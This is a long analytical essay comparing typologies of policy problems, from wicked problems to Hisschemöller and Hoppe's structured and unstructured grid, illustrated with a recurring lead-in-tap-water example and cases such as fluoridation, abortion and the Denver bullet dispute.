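Several critics still use the term "wicked" but reject a sharp division between wicked problems and others. Brian Head, a political scientist at the University of Queensland, would place wicked features on a continuum or in a typology with more than two types (*Forty years of wicked problems literature*, 2019). His three dimensions, described on the LSE Impact Blog (2022), are complexity, uncertainty of knowledge, and divergence of values. Officials can settle some technical issues quickly when the evidence is agreed and there is little conflict over values, but their standard procedures fail on big problems that combine all three difficulties.

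Uncertainty and value divergence roughly match the two axes of Hoppe's grid. Complexity separates cases that the grid puts together. Replacing 300 known lead pipes and landing on the moon both count as structured problems for Hoppe, but a town council could manage only the pipe replacement.

Alford and Head divide problems more finely. They think that treating all wicked problems as equally wicked has done practical harm, because it makes each problem look too tangled for anyone to know where to start and suggests that only a complete transformation would count as success. Their table has three rows, for how clear the problem and its solution are, and three columns, for how far knowledge and interests are divided among the people involved. They call one corner tame and the opposite corner wicked, with moderate cases in between. The nine cells are filled here with versions of the tap-water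 story.

| | Knowledge and interests are shared | Knowledge is scattered, but people broadly agree | Knowledge is scattered and interests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem and solution are clear** | The company has a full list of lead pipes and replaces them (tame) | Each owner knows only about one house, and all of them help | Some owners hide their lead pipes to avoid the bill |
| **Problem is clear, solution is not** | The lead pipes are out of reach, and the company's chemists look for a treatment | Several laboratories each know part of a treatment and pool their results | The laboratories guard their results, and some residents reject any new chemical |
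| **Neither is clear** | The source is unknown, and one trusted team investigates | Plumbers, doctors and landlords each have clues and share them | Clues are scattered, and people want different things (wicked) |

Problems in the bottom-left and top-right cells are equally far from the tame corner, but they need different responses. The first town needs research, and the second needs some way to deal with owners who gain by hiding what they know. Calling both problems "moderately wicked" would leave out this difference.

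The table also has no column for people who share all their knowledge but have opposed interests. It therefore has no place for the town that knows about its 300 pipes, can pay to replace 100 and disagrees about whose to replace. The older two-axis grid does have a cell for that town.

Alford and Head also list six conditions that make a problem more wicked. The table already includes four of them in some form: technical complexity, facts that nobody can know, knowledge scattered among many people, and conflicting interests. The other two are that people may frame a problem so that some of the knowledge gets far too much or too little attention, and that some participants may be powerful enough to overwhelm the rest. Anyone who measures only disagreement could miss this imbalance of power, because tenants who are afraid to contradict their landlords may appear to agree with them.

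Researchers are still proposing new scales. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, summarises a framework that Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco published in June 2026. It has two dimensions, the complexity of the system and the divergence of the stakeholders, and it takes its examples from the COVID-19 pandemic:

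- Delivering food to vulnerable people during a lockdown is low on both dimensions.
- Allocating a hospital's resources to COVID patients involves a complex system but little divergence.
- Setting rules for remote work involves a manageable system but a lot of divergence.
- Protecting the public's mental health during the pandemic is high on both.

In this framework, stakeholder divergence includes differences in knowledge, values and power. A town whose residents disagree about where its lead comes from would therefore fall in the same cell as one whose residents disagree about who should pay, although laboratory tests could help settle only the first disagreement. This makes the framework less useful than the grid for choosing a decision procedure.

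*Beyond ‘wicked problems’* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, warns that typologies built on a few characteristics can misclassify problems, and recommends profiling the forms of complexity in each case. A profile loses less information, but it is harder to act on. Even if an official only marked each of Alford and Head's six conditions as present or absent, there would be 64 possible profiles, and nobody has tested a procedure for each.

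### Coping, taming and solving

Noordegraaf, Douglas and colleagues (2019), in *Weaknesses of wickedness*, argue that theories of wickedness are popular because they connect uncertain, political issues with hopeful strategies for building networks, trust and learning. Falk Daviter, who studies public administration at the University of Potsdam, asks in *Coping, taming or solving* (2017) what such strategies are supposed to achieve if, as nearly everyone in this literature says, nobody can solve a wicked problem. He identifies three strategies that governments might follow.

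The most popular advice still amounts to *solving*. One version is for governments to bring everyone with a stake into the decision. Another, known as joined-up government, is to coordinate all departments from the centre. Daviter points out that these conflict, because more participants make coordination harder, and he cites evidence against each. When Sweden moved wildlife management decisions to lower levels and gave stakeholders a larger part in them, researchers found that deliberation got worse. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the United States gathered much of its crisis administration into the Department of Homeland Security. Studies found that the focus on terrorism drew staff and attention away from other dangers and left the country less prepared.

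*Taming* means cutting off a manageable part of the problem and giving it to a body that already has suitable expertise, as governments do when they leave monetary policy to a central bank. It is quick and easy to administer, but officials stop asking whether they have understood the problem. If a government leaves drug use to the police, it will get more arrests, but the number of arrests is a poor measure of whether the drug problem is shrinking, and prison does damage of its own. Daviter observes that taming is the most widely practised of the three strategies and has the least theory behind it.

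Governments *cope* with a problem by letting several agencies work on it in their own ways, even if their efforts overlap or partly contradict each other. These governments try to move away from evident harms without first agreeing on an ideal, and they keep revising what they do. Daviter traces this idea to David Braybrooke and Charles Lindblom, who defended it in 1963, ten years before Rittel and Webber's article. By this standard, a policy is good if people notice and correct its errors quickly, even when it misses its target at first.

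Daviter does not think any of these strategies is always best. Coping is risky when a mistake would be irreversible. Some authors he cites doubt that it suits wicked problems at all, since people can correct only the errors they can see, and the effects of policies on such problems may be hard to observe. Some problems in city planning are so hard to divide that planners may have to attempt a comprehensive solution. Food safety, drug abuse and forced migration have many connected causes, but Daviter thinks separate agencies could still make reasonable progress on parts of them.

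Daviter calls this last argument tentative, and he does not compare how the three strategies performed on similar problems. But if he is roughly right, the choice of strategy depends on whether people can reverse a mistake, notice it in time and divide the work, none of which the grid records.

### What defenders keep

Scholars who use the term "wicked problem" seldom use it to measure anything. Lönngren and van Poeck conducted a mapping review, which charts how a literature uses a concept. They started with 1,547 titles from Scopus, took 100 at random, and added every title with at least ten citations. After removing duplicates and titles without an abstract, they had 201 abstracts, from which they chose 55 texts to read in full.

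Of the 55 texts reviewed, 32 used the concept of a wicked problem consistently. Another 13 applied it only in part, often introducing it at the start and then dropping it, seven only implied it, and three used "wicked problem" as an ordinary phrase. The texts contained 116 alternative terms, such as "intractable problems" and "messes", 86 of which appeared in only one text. Eight texts treated wickedness both as a feature of the world and as a way of framing it, and the reviewers suspect that many of the authors had not noticed. All but one text used the concept to challenge an established approach, promote an alternative, or both.

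These counts describe the sample better than the whole literature. Lönngren and van Poeck favoured frequently cited papers and papers that discuss the concept theoretically, so careless use is probably more common than they found. One of them did most of the coding alone, and coders can disagree about how a concept is used in an argument.

The reviewers do not conclude that researchers should give up the term. They say a concept used for measurement needs a strict definition, but a looser concept can still point people towards something they would otherwise miss. Johanna Lönngren had seen this in engineering education, where students learn to apply set methods to problems with one correct answer. Engineering teachers often welcomed the idea of wicked problems because it helped them discuss the limits of those methods. The reviewers think the term may have lost some of its force in social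 policy, where scholars have debated these limits for more than forty years.

Head defends the concept on similar grounds. He credits Rittel and Webber with showing that more data cannot settle a conflict of values and that technical expertise has limits on contested issues, although he thinks they gave little guidance on how to do better. Even Arrhenius and Roussos grant that templates and simple rules do not easily solve complex problems. A warning against overconfident experts can be sound even if no sharp boundary separates the problems it covers from the rest. The warning can also be overdone. Lönngren and van Poeck report that Noordegraaf's and Termeer's groups both feared that the label would discourage people from trying, and that other critics accuse its users of using it to excuse failure.

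Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber’s Dilemmas*, think that both sides have been focusing on the wrong part of the 1973 article. They consider three dilemmas at its end more basic than the ten properties: no theory of what is good for society will satisfy everybody, no theory can remove the wickedness of problems, and none can reconcile demands for equality with the variety of things people want. None of the papers they had read discussed these dilemmas explicitly. If the dilemmas are real, every policy will disappoint somebody, even with better methods. Pesch and Vermaas therefore advise officials to treat protest as information about which goals a decision has sacrificed.

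This advice applies to all public policy, so it doesn't help sort one problem from another. An official who wants to learn from a protest also has to find out whether it reflects a disagreement about values or about facts, a distinction that Pesch and Vermaas do not draw. Their examples of recent protests include campaigns against vaccination. A parent who objects to compulsion is defending a value that the policy may have neglected, but a parent who believes a false report about side effects is mistaken about a fact.

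## Which decision procedures did the first grids assign?

The sociologist James Thompson and the anthropologist Arthur Tuden were interested in organisations of every kind, not only governments. According to Hoppe, they drew their 1959 grid to link decision styles to organisational structures. One axis is whether an organisation's members share beliefs about cause and effect, and the other is whether they prefer the same outcomes. These are close to agreement on knowledge and agreement on values.

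### Computation, judgment, compromise and inspiration

MDWiki's encyclopedia entry *James D. Thompson* summarises Thompson's four procedures as computation, judgment, compromise and inspiration. The 1959 chapter pairs each with a form of organisation: computation with a bureaucracy, judgment with a collegium (a body of equals, like a panel of judges), compromise with a representative body, and inspiration with an "anomic" structure (one without settled norms).

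People who agree on both causes and outcomes can compute the answer. In the town with 300 known lead pipes and the money to replace them, anyone with the company's records and a price list would arrive at much the same plan. A bureaucracy suits this work because it splits a task among specialists who follow rules, and nobody has to ask them which outcome they prefer.

If people want the same outcome but are unsure of the cause, no rule will produce the answer, and experienced people have to make their best guess. A vote among them is a reasonable way to pool what they know. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed why. Suppose five chemists vote on two possible sources of the lead, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 68 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time,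 the majority is right only about 32 per cent of the time, so the town should poll its chemists rather than its whole population. Voting also helps less if the chemists all trained in the same laboratory and tend to make the same mistakes.

This argument works only if there is a correct answer for the voters to find. If three of five councillors want to give new pipes to infants first and two want to start with the worst streets, Condorcet's result gives no reason to think the three are right. A vote would still end the dispute, and might be a fair way to do so, but it would give the two councillors nothing. In a compromise, the council might assign 70 of its 100 pipes to infants and 30 to the worst streets. Agreement on the facts helps here, because everybody can see what they are giving up. A representative body suits bargaining because each group has a representative who can turn down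 a bad deal.

Bargainers also have to know what they want, because a council that has no idea whom to put first has nothing to trade. MDWiki describes compromise as the procedure for "uncertain" preferences, but uncertain preferences are different from conflicting ones.

When people agree on neither causes nor outcomes, they can't calculate an answer, they have no shared goal to guide their guesses, and they can't tell what a concession would be worth. Thompson thought that they then rely on an inspirational leader, often in a crisis. Such a leader might persuade people of a new diagnosis and a new aim at once, so that they could handle the problem by another procedure. Inspiration might therefore end some deadlocks, but a persuasive leader can still be wrong. It is also hard to use as advice, because a council can hire engineers, convene a panel or seat delegates, but it can't arrange for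 an inspirational leader to appear.

### Knowledge and consent

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied a similar grid to danger in *Risk and Culture* (1982). The grid's axes are knowledge, which may be certain or uncertain, and consent, which may be complete or contested. When knowledge is certain and consent complete, they call the problem technical and the remedy calculation. The remedy is research when only knowledge is uncertain, and discussion or coercion when only consent is contested. They put a question mark in the cell where knowledge is uncertain and consent is contested.

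Research is a different remedy from Thompson and Tuden's judgment because it delays the decision, while a panel that uses its judgment decides now. The town with the unknown source of lead should probably do research if the tests take three weeks and filters can protect the children meanwhile. If the tests would take three years and there were no filters, it would do better to guess. Neither grid includes the harm that waiting could do.

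"Coercion" covers a lot of ordinary government, though the word sounds alarming beside "compromise". For example, a minority that loses a vote on a tax still has to pay it. Thompson and Tuden's label, "compromise", makes it easy to forget that bargaining sometimes fails and that some people may then have to obey a decision they oppose.

Douglas and Wildavsky placed the modern dispute about technological risk in the fourth cell, the one with the question mark. They argued that most people cannot be aware of most dangers most of the time, so nobody can calculate the total risk they face. People have to choose which dangers to worry about, and Douglas and Wildavsky explained those choices partly by the culture people live in. If that is right, research alone will not end a dispute about risk, because people who fear different things will want different research. This explains why disputes in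 the fourth cell are difficult, but it doesn't give a council a way to settle them.

### The scientist's task in each cell

The political scientist Yaron Ezrahi asked in *Utopian and Pragmatic Rationalism* (1980) what scientific advisers should do under the same four combinations. He was arguing against people he called utopian rationalists, who regard politics as an obstacle to the use of knowledge. In his view, they generalise from the one combination in which politicians agree on the goal and scientists agree on the facts.

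The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme came close to that situation. Their aims were settled, so advisers could concentrate on the most effective and economical way to reach them. Ezrahi thought people wrongly took these successes as a standard for policy on schools, welfare and crime, where both kinds of agreement are usually missing.

Ezrahi's example of agreed aims and disputed science is the polio vaccine developed by Jonas Salk. An Act of Congress in 1955 consolidated support for preventing polio epidemics, but qualified scientists were still divided over whether the vaccine was effective and safe. He says that advisers in such cases should make clear the range of reasonable scientific opinion. This is useful because scientists who can't choose between three treatments may all agree that a fourth is worthless, and a politician who hears only that the experts disagree may feel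 free to pick the fourth.

Scientists can sometimes shrink the range by agreeing on a test. During an American dispute over whether a battery additive worked, the director of the National Bureau of Standards tried to get all parties to agree in advance to accept the result of a public experiment. Ezrahi lists this among attempts to create an impression of consensus by administrative means. That seems harsh, because a test both sides accepted beforehand gives the losing side a reason to change its mind, provided the dispute really is about whether something works.

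When scientists agree on the facts but politicians disagree about the aim, Ezrahi would have advisers explain the costs and consequences of each policy. Most American scientists accepted that adding fluoride to drinking water at the proper level would reduce tooth decay and was reasonably safe. Opponents asked whether anyone had the right to decide what other people consume. Between 1950 and 1966, communities held 952 referenda on fluoridation and rejected it in 566, almost 60 per cent.

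These votes also show that the grids differ in whose agreement on knowledge counts. Ezrahi considers agreement among scientists, while Thompson and Tuden consider what the people making the decision believe, and in a referendum those people are the voters. If many voters doubted that fluoride was safe, the town had no agreement on knowledge in Thompson and Tuden's sense, even if the dentists all agreed. An adviser who explained the consequences of each option to such voters would not help much, because they would not believe the explanation.

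Ezrahi's main example of disagreement about both science and aims is the American controversy over missiles designed to shoot down other missiles. In 1969 Albert Wohlstetter, who supported the system, asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine the professional conduct of some of the system's critics. The society's committee reported in 1971 that some scientists had confused analysis with advocacy when they testified to Congress. It thought the calculations were simple enough for professionals to agree at least on where their assumptions differed. The critics replied that there had never been general agreement on the technical facts, and that operations research was too narrow a basis for judging the system.

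Ezrahi calls this situation "not congenial" to a technical adviser and recommends no procedure for it. Scientists who back a disputed policy without their colleagues' support lose their reputation for objectivity, and each side's scientific claims start to look like politics. The committee suggested that opponents should at least work out where their assumptions differ. This is probably more useful than anything in Ezrahi's discussion of the case, although the critics had a fair point that operations researchers shouldn't choose the list of assumptions alone.

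### Tornadoes and abortion

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, gave the best-known version of this contrast in his book *The Honest Broker*. According to a critical review in American Scientist (2008), he asks readers to imagine being in an auditorium with fifty other people. In one scenario, the group must decide whether to shelter in the basement from an approaching tornado. In the other, it must decide whether to allow abortion in its community. Information about when and where the tornado will strike could settle the first question, but no amount of new information would bring the two sides together on the second.

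People also use information differently in the two cases. The economist David Pannell's *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (Pannell Discussions, 2007) reproduces a list of Pielke's contrasts. In tornado politics people use information to assess the alternatives and want a comprehensive analysis, whereas in abortion politics they use it to justify decisions they have already made, so they want a selective one. Pielke considers neither kind of politics better.

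*Values*, the chapter of Pielke (2007) that contains the thought experiment, contrasts situations of "values consensus and low uncertainty" with the opposite circumstances. But the people in the auditorium start out very uncertain, since they don't know where the tornado is going. Their problem is easy for science because a forecaster may be able to tell them before they have to move. The scientists arguing about Salk's vaccine could not settle their question on the politicians' timetable. So what seems to matter is whether anyone can reduce the uncertainty in time.

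Pielke describes four roles for an adviser and illustrates them with a visitor who asks where to eat. A *pure scientist* explains what a healthy diet contains. A *science arbiter* answers the visitor's factual questions, like a hotel concierge. An *issue advocate* steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and an *honest broker of policy alternatives* describes all the restaurants and leaves the choice to the visitor. In a podcast from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), Pielke gives the committees that advise on vaccine approval as an example of science arbiters.

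These roles come from a separate grid, whose axes are the adviser's views of science and of democracy. Pielke says the adviser can act as a pure scientist or an arbiter where people share values and uncertainty is low, but elsewhere has to choose between advocacy and honest brokering. The second rule covers three quite different situations. An adviser would face the same choice in a town that wants to get rid of its lead but can't find the source as in a town divided over abortion. Ezrahi's version is better on this point, because the first town needs to hear how far its chemists disagree and the second needs to hear what each law would do.

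In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke says that a good system needs people in all four roles, and he does not want every scientist to become an honest broker. He thinks advocacy already attracts plenty of scientists, so arbitration and honest brokering need support from institutions.

One of the two objections in the American Scientist review is that new knowledge can move a question from abortion politics to tornado politics. For example, techniques for reprogramming ordinary cells might defuse the dispute over embryonic stem cells by giving researchers a method that nobody finds objectionable. This is a good reason to check periodically whether a moral dispute still depends on a technical limitation. It doesn't show that the two kinds of politics are the same, since a new technique would leave people as divided as before about the moral status of an embryo.

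The other objection is that experts sometimes help most by narrowing the options. In 1984 Britain's Warnock Commission proposed allowing research on embryos up to 14 days old, under state regulation, but not afterwards. The reviewer credits the commission's limit with being politically acceptable. An honest broker would have described many possible limits and recommended none. The case therefore counts against treating the honest broker as the best adviser for every moral dispute. But it fits Thompson and Tuden's grid well, because the limit is a compromise between people who want no embryo research and people who want no limit.

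Some people will not compromise on abortion itself, because they regard it as killing, but they can sometimes still negotiate about conditions such as a waiting period. Hoppe reports that the Dutch debate began with whether abortion was permissible in principle, then moved to the conditions under which it might be permissible and the procedures for setting those conditions.

Charles Lindblom, one of the originators of the coping strategy that Daviter describes, doubted that analysts could be neutral. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* presents his alternative, a "thoughtful partisan" who admits to serving some interests and values but tries to help people solve the problem together. Scientists can disclose their sympathies more easily than they can get rid of them. But a town with only one chemist would hear from only one partisan, so Lindblom's proposal works better where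 each side can find its own expert.

### When people agree on neither facts nor aims

Ronald Heifetz explains his three situations through a doctor and a patient, in a book passage that the Harvard blog post *Leadership* (2013) reproduces. A Type I problem is one the doctor can fix, such as an infection that medicine will cure. Heart disease can be Type II because the doctor can recommend drugs, exercise and less stress, but only the patient can decide what to give up and then do it. In Type III, which often includes chronic illness and approaching death, even the problem is unclear. The doctor can usually find something to prescribe, but Heifetz warns that prescribing may be a way to avoid working out what the patient now faces. None of the three situations is a dispute between people who want different things.

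| | Thompson and Tuden | Douglas and Wildavsky | Ezrahi: the adviser's task | Pielke: the adviser's role | Heifetz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | Computation | Calculation | Find the most effective means | Pure scientist or science arbiter | The expert fixes it |
| **Moderately structured, ends agreed** | Judgment | Research | Set out the range of scientific opinion | Issue advocate or honest broker | The expert and the people affected share the work |
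| **Moderately structured, means agreed** | Compromise | Discussion or coercion | Explain the costs and consequences of each policy | Issue advocate or honest broker | No clear place |
| **Unstructured** | Inspiration | Left open | No suitable technical task | Issue advocate or honest broker | A leader helps people learn what the problem is |

The schemes agree most on structured problems, where they all rely on experts. In the middle rows, they differ mostly because they address different questions. Thompson and Tuden's advice is compatible with Ezrahi's, since a council can bargain over its pipes while an adviser explains the consequences of each deal.

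In the bottom row, Thompson and Tuden expect a leader to supply an answer, while Heifetz thinks the leader doesn't have one and should get everybody else to work on the problem. Heifetz's advice seems safer, because people who work on a diagnosis themselves have some chance to notice its faults. But it takes longer, which matters in the crises where people are most inclined to look for an inspiring leader. Pielke's honest broker could help by describing options that nobody has considered, but people who disagree about what the problem is may not accept the same list. Hisschemöller and Hoppe later proposed that people work out together which problem they are trying to solve.

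Ezrahi describes one case in which people reached a decision despite both kinds of disagreement. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet that would be better at stopping a person from shooting back. Civil rights campaigners objected that it would cause worse injuries and endanger bystanders. Each side brought its own experts, and they reached a deadlock. Specialists in human judgment then tried to sort out the claims of the ballistics and medical experts, but could not derive a clear standard from what the politicians wanted. They could continue only after the city council agreed to give equal weight to stopping effectiveness, injury and danger to bystanders. They then used that formula to recommend a bullet.

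The choice of weights can change which bullet wins, and no ballistics expert can say which weights are correct. Suppose one bullet scores 9 out of 10 for stopping effectiveness but 3 on each of the two safety criteria, and another scores 6 on all three. With equal weights, the second bullet wins by 6 to 5. If stopping effectiveness counts for 60 per cent and each safety criterion for 20, the first wins by 6.6 to 6.

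Ezrahi therefore denies that scientific advice resolved the dispute. He says that the politicians suspended their disagreement by adopting an arbitrary formula, and that this was exceptional. He is right that the decisive step came from the politicians, but the method still usefully separated the question for the experts from the question for the council. This was possible because both sides in Denver accepted that they were choosing a bullet, and their objections could be reduced to three criteria that a council could weigh. The tenants in the tap-water town, who think the real problem is their landlords, would not have agreed to score water treatments.

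## How do Hisschemöller and Hoppe tell structured from unstructured problems?

Matthijs Hisschemöller and Robert Hoppe, both Dutch political scientists, proposed a procedure for the cell that Douglas and Wildavsky had marked with a question mark. Hisschemöller developed the scheme in a 1993 thesis, *De democratie van problemen* ("The democracy of problems"), on how the content of a policy problem relates to the way politicians decide it. Two years later, he and Hoppe published the article *Coping with intractable controversies*. According to de Kraker and Dijk, in *Sustainability Assessment*, it drew on studies of where to put hazardous facilities and was meant to explain why some disputes never end. They blamed policymakers who treat unstructured problems as if they were structured, an argument that required the four types. Hoppe gave the types a larger role in his book *The Governance of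 Problems* (2010), where he connected them to styles of policymaking and forms of democracy. Hoppe took his article *The social and political construction of public policy problems* from the book's 2011 edition.

The knowledge axis changed slightly between the 1995 article and Hoppe's book. As de Kraker and Dijk describe it, the axis first measured whether people agree on which kinds of knowledge are relevant, and later mainly how certain policymakers are of the knowledge they have. Suppose the water company in the tap-water town trusts its readings from kitchen taps, while parents want the council to use their children's blood tests. Even if both sets of figures were accurate, the two sides would still disagree about which to use. The 1995 version captures this dispute, but somebody who asks only about certainty could miss it.

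### Hoppe's examples

Hoppe borrows Rittel and Webber's examples of structured problems, which are paving roads, building houses, supplying clean water and laying sewers. He adds much of medicine, because its treatments have been tested and nearly everyone accepts the aims of preventing disease and relieving pain. His list of medicine's aims also includes avoiding premature death and pursuing a peaceful death, which can conflict in a patient's care. Hoppe accepts that some medical problems are not structured, and puts euthanasia in a different cell. It is therefore safer to classify particular questions than whole fields.

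His examples of moderately structured problems where people agree on the ends include traffic safety, fine particles in the air, and obesity. Hardly anyone wants more road deaths or dirtier air, but policymakers are unsure which measures would work. He also includes the economic goals of high national output and low inflation, though these fit less well. Most people favour low inflation, but their priorities differ, so they disagree about how many jobs it is worth.

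The Dutch abortion debate is Hoppe's main example of a problem where people agree on the means. By the time it reached the political agenda, doctors had a new and fully safe technique, so the dispute was over whether the law should allow it. He also lists same-sex marriage, capital punishment and gun control. American scholars call these issues "morality policy", because they involve basic ideas of right and wrong and people need little information to take a side. But the two sides in the gun debate also disagree about whether particular laws would reduce shootings, so at least part of that problem belongs in the unstructured cell.

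Hoppe's unstructured problems include car mobility and the building of nuclear power plants in the Netherlands in the 1980s. Policymakers see that many people are unhappy with the current situation, but don't trust the available knowledge. People may be bitterly divided over values, or may keep changing their minds about what they want. These problems are also connected to others. A wider road might shorten one queue of cars but add noise in the next town and take passengers from the railway, and each effect gives someone a new reason to object.

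Hoppe defines all four types by what policymakers perceive. Taken literally, this would mean that policymakers could never be wrong about a problem's type. But he also says that they may treat a problem as structured when other people find it much more controversial, which makes sense only if those people's views count. An official classifying a problem therefore has to find out what other people think of it.

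### Old and new names

The names of the two middle types have changed, which makes them easy to confuse, and de Kraker and Dijk complain about the terminology. Hisschemöller's *Participation as Knowledge Production and the Limits of Democracy* (2005), which draws on both the thesis and the article, calls a problem "moderately structured" if people agree on values but not on knowledge, and "badly structured" if they agree on knowledge but not on values. Hoppe calls both types moderately structured and adds "ends" or "means" to show what people agree on. Hoppe and Turnbull instead add the source of the difficulty, so their "uncertainty" type is the same as Hoppe's "ends" type.

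| People agree on | Hisschemöller | Hoppe | Hoppe and Turnbull | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and values | Structured | Structured | Structured | Ruling |
| Values only | Moderately structured | Moderately structured (ends) | Moderately structured (uncertainty) | Negotiation |
| Knowledge only | Badly structured | Moderately structured (means) | Moderately structured (ambivalence) | Accommodation |
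| Neither | Unstructured | Unstructured | Unstructured | Learning |

The phrase "badly structured" suggests that a disagreement about values is worse than one about knowledge. Hoppe's labels drop this ranking, but Hoppe and Turnbull partly restore it. They expect low to medium political distance between people who are uncertain about knowledge, and medium to high distance between people who disagree about values. That seems right for abortion, but less so for neighbours who disagree about which street should get new water pipes first.

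Hisschemöller pairs each type of problem with the procedure in the last column, and Hoppe and Turnbull pair them in much the same way. Hoppe (2022) lists the four procedures in the same order in *Public engagement and deliberative designs*, a chapter of the 2010 book. He wants governments to be able to use all four and to shift between them as the dominant view of a problem changes.

### Ruling and negotiation

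Under *ruling*, experts such as engineers, doctors, lawyers or social workers make the decision and a bureaucracy carries it out. Hisschemöller thinks ruling works as long as people agree that a question is technical and believe the experts are impartial. The public then has little part in the decision, and may not want one, since nobody has a rival diagnosis or aim to put forward.

Hisschemöller uses Britain as his example of ruling. He cites Sheila Jasanoff, who studied the scare over BSE, a cattle disease, and found that the British trusted scientific advisers more for their personal standing than for their reasoning. Advisers often reported to ministers in confidence, and the reports they published rarely recorded any disagreement. This makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the experts really agree, as ruling requires. Britain also holds public inquiries, where residents can challenge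 a plan, but the inspector in charge decides which of their arguments count as expert knowledge. According to Hisschemöller, unwelcome knowledge gets into such a system mainly when voters elect a new government or new people join the staff and the expert networks.

*Negotiation* is a surprising choice for people who share values, because Thompson and Tuden had assigned compromise to people who want different outcomes and judgment to those unsure about causes. Hisschemöller argues that people who share values differ mainly in their interests, such as who should pay. They can rank the options on a single scale, so one side may accept a worse option if it gets something in return. Organised groups take part by lobbying. His model is the United States, where lobbying is a normal part of government and experts have to defend their advice in public.

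But people can't find the cause of a problem by bargaining over it, as Hisschemöller himself recognizes. In a negotiation, each side uses the science that strengthens its case and either ignores independent findings or turns them into support for a position it already holds. He cites the political scientist Paul Sabatier's estimate that rival coalitions need at least ten years to learn from each other's evidence. Hisschemöller concludes that negotiation stops working once the dispute over knowledge outweighs the dispute over interests, and that the parties may then go to court.

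This is awkward for the scheme, because this cell is for problems where the knowledge is uncertain or disputed. Negotiation is better for deciding who should pay for a remedy than for finding out which remedy would work. Hoppe and Turnbull improve on the pairing by adding a search for knowledge to the negotiation. In the town that can't find the source of its lead, the company and the landlords could bargain over the cost of the tests and leave the testing to a chemist.

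### Accommodation and learning

*Accommodation* is meant for people who will not trade away their convictions. The political scientist Arend Lijphart used the term for Dutch politics between 1917 and 1967, when religious and other groups lived largely separate lives. If a majority had outvoted the others, it might have oppressed them or broken up the political system. The groups' leaders therefore agreed to disagree, gave each other what amounted to a veto, and kept their talks secret from their followers. Accommodation leaves very little room for public participation, since followers might reject the concessions their leaders had made.

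Hisschemöller finds milder forms of accommodation in environmental policy. Opponents may accept a broad principle, such as precaution or sustainability, because it is too abstract to affect the choices that divide them, such as whether to approve a particular power station. This can build trust, but he warns that the policy may be merely symbolic.

The Dutch abortion debate is quite a good example of accommodation, since it moved from whether abortion was permissible to the conditions and procedures for it. People who disagree about whether abortion is ever right may still agree on whom a woman should consult before having one.

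The town that can replace only 100 of its 300 lead pipes fits less well. Hoppe's grid puts it in the cell for accommodation, but secret talks between leaders would be excessive when an ordinary bargain could settle the matter. This is because Hoppe counts interests as part of the value axis. Hisschemöller separates the two, and assigns negotiation to conflicts of interest and accommodation to conflicts of values. His distinction leads to better advice here, because the right approach depends on whether people can trade what they disagree about.

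For unstructured problems, Hisschemöller and Hoppe recommend *learning*, which involves the most public participation of their four strategies. As de Kraker and Dijk describe it, officials bring together people whose views are as diverse as the problem requires and let them introduce as much conflicting information as possible. The participants argue in several rounds and may come to see the problem differently. If it works, the officials' own view comes to include points they had previously excluded.

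The other procedures all need something that people with an unstructured problem lack. Experts can rule only if others accept that the question is technical. Bargainers need a common scale, and Hisschemöller says that leaders need agreed facts to reach an accommodation. Learning is meant to work without any of these, and it treats the participants as sources of knowledge. Hisschemöller argues that people with a stake in a problem often know things because of that stake. For example, a plumber who earns a living by replacing brass fittings has an interest in blaming them for the lead, but also knows which ones corrode.

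Hisschemöller admits that this kind of learning is rare and that democracies have few institutions for it. Hoppe and Turnbull list following a leader and ad hoc experiments as the usual politics of unstructured problems. Learning through open debate is therefore mostly a recommendation of Hisschemöller and Hoppe, whereas ruling, negotiation and accommodation are also common in government. In practice, people with an unstructured problem may end up following someone like Thompson and Tuden's inspirational leader.

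### Does the type of problem explain the procedure?

Hisschemöller illustrates ruling with Britain, negotiation with the United States and accommodation with the Netherlands. These examples make the procedures easy to picture but weaken the case for matching them to problems. If the British tend to leave all kinds of questions to trusted experts, the procedure depends more on the country than on the problem. Hisschemöller says he wanted to develop hypotheses in his chapter, not test one.

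Hoppe (2022) argues in *Problem types and types of policy politics* that a national political system can deal with only a few issues at a time, so most work goes on in separate policy areas, each with its own participants and habits. Within one country, engineers could therefore decide how to build roads while party leaders looked for an accommodation on abortion. A researcher could test this by comparing policy areas in the same country, but Hoppe and Turnbull still present the link between problem types and styles of politics as a hypothesis.

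Other researchers have tried a similar approach to public participation. *The split ladder of participation* (2015) describes four ideal-typical circumstances and explains what form participation should take in each and what it should aim for. It applies the model to cases in Argentina, Chile and two Canadian provinces. Four cases can show that such categories are usable, but they are too few to show that governments do better by choosing the form of participation this way.

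A later review, *The split ladder of participation A literature review and dynamic path forward* (2024), reports that 162 papers had cited the model. It also draws attention to trust and power, neither of which is an axis of Hisschemöller and Hoppe's grid, and suggests that low trust can be an opportunity to get people involved. That could matter for a structured problem if, for example, residents distrust the water company. A council might then want them to watch the engineers work, even though nobody has yet disputed the plan.

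### Unstructured, wicked or merely complicated

Hoppe treats "wicked" as another word for "unstructured", and he objects to how writers on government reform use it. He cites a book by Perri 6 and colleagues that defines a problem as wicked if it crosses departmental boundaries and no single agency can readily solve it. Hoppe replies that this definition would make almost any problem wicked. Putting a man on the moon would be extremely wicked, because it is a huge task of organisation and engineering. Yet people did it, and Hoppe considers it a structured problem that was very complex to manage. For him, a problem is wicked when political conflict and puzzlement about knowledge are so mixed that nobody can separate them.

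This is a good objection to the definition, because an official who needs three departments to cooperate has a different difficulty from one whose public disagrees about what to do. But the moon landing is a less clear example, because when the United States adopted the goal in 1961, its engineers had not yet worked out how to reach it. If the problem was already structured, "certain knowledge" has to include confidence that research will supply the missing answers. People could have had the same confidence about finding a cure for a disease, and if the research had failed, they would have been wrong to call that problem structured.

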